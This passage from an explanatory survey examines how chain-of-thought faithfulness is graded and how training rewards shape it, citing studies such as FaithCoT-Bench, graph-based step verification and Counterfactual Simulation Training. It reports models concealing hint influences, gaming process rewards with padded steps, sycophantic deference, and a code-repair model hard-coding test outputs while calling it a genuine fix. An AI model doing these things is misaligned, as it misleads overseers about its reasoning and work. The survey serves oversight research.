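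Training helped much more with wrong solutions than with right ones. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models as critics on resampled results, then tested them on responses not used in training. On responses with wrong final answers, the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling. On responses with right answers, they scored 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. Of the 0.5% of steps the critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions and 8% to 16% in right ones.

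Part of the gap probably arises because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, so a critic can do well by looking for where the wrong answer appears. Du and colleagues raise this possibility, and another of their results supports it. They also trained critics to find the steps that changed the chance of the *right* answer, which in a wrong solution means finding where the model went wrong. Relative to guessing, these critics did no better on wrong solutions than on right ones.

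The results for right answers matter more to a grader, because those solutions earn a model credit for reasoning well. Critics based on the largest model did little better than those based on the smallest, which may mean that the text contains little information about which steps mattered. The experiment can't rule out that all the critics simply needed more or better training data. But there is good reason to expect a limit, because the advantage of a step depends on what the model would have written otherwise, and a single rationale doesn't contain those alternatives. A reader would have to know what the model usually writes to tell a lucky insight from a step it takes every time.

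### Faithfulness labels made by reading

Some graders ask a judge whether a rationale is faithful. Testing such a judge requires rationales whose faithfulness is known. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts in language-model reasoning labeled 1,183 rationales by four models, on logic, algebra, biology and questions that invite common misconceptions. The experts worked separately, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and then checked each other's labels. Cases that remained unresolved were discarded. *FaithCoT-Bench* reports an agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.81 to 0.97, but this was measured after the discussions, so it doesn't show that the experts would have agreed as closely if they had judged independently.

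The experts couldn't see the models' internal reasoning, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so they judged faithfulness by signs in the text. Eight signs counted as evidence of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipping an essential step and elaborating on the chosen option while neglecting the others. The experts were told to accept a rationale as faithful, even if it contained errors, if it seemed to record the model's real reasoning.

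Some of these signs are good evidence, such as the unexplained jump from 81 to 72 in the baker's solution. Others depend on the reader's impression. When asked what the word "coma" originally stood for, the model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled this unfaithful because they said it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion follows fairly naturally from the etymology. The only reason given for another label was that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

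Wrongly calling a rationale faithful is harder to catch than wrongly calling one unfaithful. If a model has memorised an answer and writes three flawless lines above it, the text shows none of the eight signs, so a reader would call the rationale faithful. A label of "unfaithful" may therefore be right when it rests on a visible break, but a label of "faithful" means little more than that the experts found nothing suspicious.

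The experts marked 23% of the rationales with right answers as unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. Rationales may actually be unfaithful more often when the answer is wrong. The experts may also have found bad reasoning less believable as an account of what the model did, despite their instructions.

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven ways of detecting the rationales labelled unfaithful, including a random baseline. They scored each method by F1, given as a percentage, which is high only if the method finds most of the unfaithful rationales and raises few false alarms. A judge model that read the whole rationale usually did best, scoring from 42 to 79, while one that looked for errors step by step usually did worse. Tests that edit the text had uneven results. For example, the test that adds a mistake scored 67 for Llama 3.1 8B on algebra problems but 15 for GPT-4o-mini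 on biology. Methods based on the model's output probabilities were mostly weak.

The judge model had an advantage in this comparison because its instructions described the signs that the experts used. Both looked for those signs in the same text, so a high score shows that a judge model can imitate a human reader. An editing test that disagrees with the experts might be wrong, or it might have detected a dependence that no reader could see.

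Shen and colleagues also conclude that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in stronger models, because the judge's F1 scores were mostly lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the experts labelled fewer of these models' rationales unfaithful, and F1 tends to fall when unfaithful cases are rarer. Random guessing also scored lower for these models on most of the datasets. The results are mixed when measured by kappa, which allows for chance agreement. On the logic questions, the judge's kappa was higher for GPT-4o-mini (0.59) than for Llama (0.46), but lower for Gemini (0.30).

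### Inspecting the computation instead

Someone with access to a model's weights doesn't have to rely on the text. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a wrong step leaves a recognisable pattern inside the network. Their method, which they first described in 2025, works on Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

1. Replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute that does approximately the same job with features like those that Lindsey and colleagues traced.
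2. For each written step, trace which features and input words influenced the output, and draw the result as a graph.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

On GSM8K, the classifier ranked a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of ten simpler methods, which used the model's output probabilities or internal states without a graph, did so 63% of the time. On artificial arithmetic problems, the figures were 92% and 76%.

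The GSM8K result is too weak for practical grading. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. Since 6.6% of the steps were wrong, it would flag 63 wrong steps and about 740 correct ones in every 1,000. The patterns also differed between tasks. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on the artificial arithmetic scored 57%, and one trained on true-or-false logic scored 44%, which is worse than guessing.

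This isn't evidence that inspecting the computation works better than reading the text, because none of the ten rival methods was a judge or a process reward model that reads the step. The GSM8K labels also came from a reader, the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which saw the problem, the right answer and the earlier steps. The classifier therefore learned to predict a text reader's verdicts from the computation. Zhao and colleagues checked this judge against people on the artificial problems. The judge and the people agreed on 84% of the steps, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26 because nearly all the steps were correct.

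The method also takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text using 32 high-end graphics processors, and every step needs its own graph. They present the method as a scientific instrument, not a practical grader.

The main advantage of graphing a model's internal computation is that the graph can help explain an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the remaining 7, and ended with 105. The graph for that step contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues switched this feature off and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer. Someone reading only the written steps can see that the multiplication came too early, but not what in the network produced it. Zhao and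 colleagues describe only two such repairs, so it is unclear how often one would work.

The classifier predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the step describes what the model did, so even a perfect version would address only premise 1. Checking whether a step describes what the model did would require comparing the meaning of the features with the meaning of the step, as Lindsey and colleagues did by hand for 36 + 59. The classifier ignores what individual features mean and uses only summary numbers from the graph, such as counts and densities.

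## Effects of training on graded rationales

Developers also use grades as rewards in training, so a high grade makes similar text more likely. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to the baker's problem and writes careless steps above it. If training rewards correct steps, the model may learn to write three correct lines and still take the 3 from memory. It may instead learn to work from those lines, or combine the two. The grade for the steps rises in every case, but premise 2 holds in only some of them.

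Rewards differ in what they score, and so in what a model can learn from them.

| Reward for | What training checks in the baker's solution | How a model could score well without relying on its steps |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | It ends in 3 | Recall the 3 and write anything above it |
| The look of each step | The three lines seem correct and clear | Write flawless lines above a recalled 3 |
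| A measured link between steps and behaviour | The answer changes when the text is shorter, or a reader can predict the answer to a changed problem | Learn to answer wrongly whenever the text stops early |

### Rewards for the final answer

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use a short calculation to show how an answer reward can favour flawed reasoning. Let *α* be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, all of which reach the right answer, and *ε* the chance that a flawed attempt reaches it anyway. Then

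expected reward = *α* + *ε*(1 − *α*)

With *α* = 0.7 and *ε* = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.76. Training could raise it to 0.82 either by increasing the share of valid reasoning, *α*, to 0.775 or by doubling *ε* to 0.4. In the second case, the model has only become better at reaching right answers through bad reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what answer rewards did to the steps of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 reasoning tasks. To measure dependence, they cut each rationale short at every token and compared two probabilities of the model's answer, *p<sub>k</sub>* after the first *k* tokens and *p<sub>T</sub>* after the full text:

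dependence = average over *k* of JS(*p<sub>k</sub>*, *p<sub>T</sub>*)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. Another measure was sufficiency. GPT-4o-mini read each rationale with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it, and the rationale passed if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. A solution that ends in "27 ÷ 9 =" would pass, because GPT-4o-mini can work out the 3 without seeing the question.

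Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Rewarding answers therefore doesn't reliably strengthen the link between steps and answer, though these counts don't show that it usually weakens the link. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the steps appear to have been unnecessary. A model that Yu and colleagues trained to answer those tasks directly was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that wrote steps. On the other tasks, the model that wrote steps was 18 points more accurate.

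Han and colleagues used their planted-argument test to compare versions of the same model at different stages of training. They tested two families of models with 7 billion parameters. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate written solutions), the pass rate fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo 3. They report that faithfulness can fall in this way even when accuracy does not. They suggest that the rewards are based on format and correct answers, not on whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer. But MiMo's pass rate barely changed after reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning (58.7%, compared with 59.3% for the base model).

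Some of the drop may reflect better reasoning. The MiMo version with both kinds of training may be harder to mislead, and a model that openly corrects the planted error fails the test for lack of influence. Lack of influence accounted for 69% of that version's failures, or about 37 of every 100 outputs. For the version with reinforcement learning alone, it accounted for 38% of failures, or about 16 of every 100 outputs. The difference of about 21 points is larger than the 12-point gap between the two versions' pass rates.

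Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped. They chose eight tasks on which answer rewards had left both measures near zero, and first trained the model to imitate rationales by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, dependence rose to about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without any examples. This is compatible with the drop that Han and colleagues found, because a model that needs its steps but corrects bad ones would score well on a test that cuts the text short and poorly on one that plants a false argument.

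### Why reasoning models disclose more

Other evidence suggests that reasoning models are more faithful than their predecessors. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave hint tests to three reasoning models and to ordinary models, including close counterparts of the three. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1's rationale described that influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. The other two reasoning models reached 47% and 68%, while no ordinary model exceeded 13%. The reasoning models still scored higher after Chua and Evans accounted for rationales that described a cue as influential when it wasn't.

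The advantage depended on the cue. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer. In Anthropic's later test, R1 disclosed only 39% of the hints, so a model can disclose far more than its predecessor and still omit most hints.

These results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues, because disclosure concerns premise 3 and a planted argument tests premise 2. A model that reads a note giving the baker's answer as 4 and writes that it will defer to the note passes the hint test. The same model might respond to a planted "6 × 12 = 81" by writing that the product is 72, then answer 3 and fail the planted-argument test. Training could easily make both responses more common.

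Han and colleagues looked at the effect of one stage of training, while Chua and Evans compared finished models that differ in several ways. Another result from Chua and Evans suggests that the style of the rationales matters more than the answer reward. A Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's rationales disclosed the professor's opinion 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did.

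Answer rewards can reduce disclosure. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with an ordinary answer reward and no hints. As training went on, the model became less and less likely to disclose the wrong hints it followed in tests. But R1's long, discursive style emerged under answer rewards, so those rewards may still increase disclosure indirectly by encouraging a model to write down more of what it considers.

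### Rewards for the look of the steps

A reward that scores the text could favour rationales that omit an influence. Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, one disclosing the cue and one not. As a stand-in for the reward models used in training, GPT-4o rated how well each response followed instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the response that didn't disclose the cue higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. A reward based only on the answer would have scored both responses the same. Chua and Evans suggest that a grader that isn't told the cue changed the answer may mistake an honest disclosure for an error. Because GPT-4o is only a rough substitute for the reward models, the result is better evidence of a risk than of how any particular model learned.

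Han and colleagues applied a publicly available reward for reasoning steps to outputs from four models trained on R1's rationales. The average reward was 0.63 when the reasoning and the answer were consistent and 0.67 when they weren't. Training on this reward would therefore do little to discourage a model from giving an answer that contradicts its reasoning, such as answering 3 bags after arguing for 4.

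Process reward models score each step for correctness, which should make them a better basis for a reward. Ye and colleagues tested two ways of combining a process reward model with a check of the final answer. The simpler way adds the average step score to the answer reward. The models trained this way learned to raise that average by writing long, repetitive steps. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% when it was trained on the answer reward alone.

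Their own method, PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which solutions to learn from:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a rule marks their answers right or wrong.
2. The process reward model scores every step, and the program averages the scores for each solution.
3. Among the solutions with right answers, the program keeps those with the highest averages. Among the others, it keeps either the lowest or a random selection.
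4. The model learns from the remaining solutions with an ordinary answer reward.

For the baker's problem, the program would rank the correct three-line solution above the one that jumps from 81 to 72, although both reach the answer 3. Accuracy rose to 51.7%.

Step scores probably contributed little to the drop in flawed solutions with right answers. Anthropic's Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of the model's right answers before reinforcement learning, 8% after training with the answer reward alone, and 6% after PROF. If the samples are comparable, most of the improvement came without step scores. Even with 1,000 solutions from each model, the remaining two-point gap would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

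The filter was also fairly weak. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. Training on rubrics against miracle steps changed the kind of flaw more than how often flaws occurred.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, penalise unsupported steps but preserve credit for valid partial work. They report fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy, and call this an improvement in faithfulness. However, support for a step falls under premise 1, and a well-supported step may still have no effect on the answer. Penalising unwanted content in rationales can also remove the content without removing the unwanted behaviour.

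### Rewards for a link between steps and behaviour

Yu and colleagues also rewarded the link directly, by adding either the dependence score or the sufficiency score to the answer reward. Rewarding one score generally improved the other as well, and accuracy was about the same as with the answer reward alone.

A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its rationale, because GPT-4o-mini would then no longer need to see the question separately. The researchers therefore checked the results with a stricter measure, which they had not used as a reward and which also removes any paraphrase of the question. Sufficiency still improved. A model can also earn the dependence reward by becoming worse at answering from an unfinished text. The rise in sufficiency suggests that the models learned more than this, but it doesn't rule out that they earned the dependence reward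 this way.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts reward rationales that help a reader predict the model's behaviour, the quality called simulatability. With a note giving the baker's answer as 4, the training would work as follows:

1. The model answers the problem with the note and without it, perhaps 4 and then 3.
2. Another model reads the first rationale and predicts the answer without the note.
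3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its rationale to acknowledge the note's influence. It tries up to ten times, until the reader predicts 3.
4. Training makes the helpful rationales more likely and the misleading ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen3 models on two-option questions about logic, ethics, law and general knowledge. Their main score for hints is

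√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that attributed every answer to a note would score 0, because the reader would never judge an answer uninfluenced. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On the logic questions, the reader detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to kinds of hint that Hase and Potts left out of training.

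In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, called the matter minor and agreed, without saying that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The new rationale satisfied premise 3 better, but the model still deferred to the user's opinion in its answer.

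The gains were much smaller when the changed question wasn't about a hint. The reader's accuracy rose by about 2 points on questions that a language model had altered in various ways, such as asking for the least instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the answers becoming easier to predict even without the rationale. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

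Training also did little to improve scores on hints against an answer, such as a note marking 3 as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score on these hints rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score on hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts trained separately on hints and on altered questions, and saw no transfer between the two. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence more than to describe their decisions in general.

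### Limiting the path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it. Their aim was to make information from the prompt reach the answer through the rationale. They tried four changes to the step in which training adjusts the model's weights:

- **Update mask.** The answer can't attend to the prompt during this step.
- **Gradient mask.** The answer can attend to the prompt, but the model doesn't learn from that connection.
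- **CoT Gradient.** Only the text of the rationale contributes directly to the adjustment.
- **FACT.** The program disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes the prompt less useful as a direct source.

Under ordinary training on the hinted arithmetic problems, a small Gemma 3 model learned to follow a professor's guess without mentioning it. All four changes made the guessed number appear in more rationales, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. But the count of mentions is a weak measure of disclosure because most of the guesses were right, so a rationale that just worked out the answer would often contain the same number.

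A better test changed the guessed number either in the rationale or in the prompt, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers:

balance = (shift from rationale − shift from prompt) ÷ (shift from rationale + shift from prompt)

If the shifts are 0.9 and 0.3, the balance is 0.5, which means the rationale has more influence than the prompt. The balance became increasingly negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with three of the changes. FACT helped less consistently. This is good evidence that the training strengthened dependence.

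In the code repair task, Gemma 3 models received faulty programs and a reward for passing visible tests. They could pass by repairing the program or by writing a table of the tests' expected outputs. With every training method, the 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because it often relied on such tables. Under ordinary training, its rationales almost never showed the table. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the table appear in the rationale much more often, but the gradient mask did not.

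A rationale can show the table without describing it honestly. In a printed example, the rationale includes the table but calls it "a corrected version" of the program. A reader who relied on that description would expect a genuine repair and would find the shortcut only by examining the code.

The most encouraging result comes from competition mathematics, where the training contained no hints. Models trained with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as models trained the ordinary way, but about 90% of the rationales that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly, whereas disclosure had declined under ordinary training. The gradient-based diagnostics also improved, but they measure something very close to what CoT Gradient alters. The hint test is stronger evidence because the model had not trained on hints.

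### Grading a trained rationale

Because training can change how often a model writes flawless steps it doesn't use, the same step grade can be strong evidence for one model and weak evidence for another. Suppose a model writes flawless steps in 90% of the runs in which it works from them, and in 30% of the runs in which it doesn't. A flawless rationale is then three times as likely when the model is using its steps:

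0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3

Now suppose that training on step scores raises these rates to 95% and 90%:

0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

The grades have improved, but a high grade is now almost no evidence of whether the model used its steps. It is still evidence for premise 1, as long as the model hasn't just learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. A grader trained on the same labels as the reward model may share the reward model's mistakes, so a high grade from it would be a poor check.

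The check therefore has to measure something that training didn't reward. If a model was trained to disclose hints in favour of an answer, testing it with hints against an answer is more informative than using more hints in favour. If a model was trained to depend on its steps when they are cut short, a grader could change 72 to 81 in a step and see whether the answer becomes 4 or the model openly corrects the number. Even a new test becomes less informative once developers train on it.

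Outsiders often don't know what a model's training rewarded, or even which version they are testing. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed far more hints in Young's test than in Anthropic's, and Young lists a possible update to the model among the reasons. Other differences between the tests may explain more of the gap, but a grader who knows only a model's name can't rule out a change in its training between tests.
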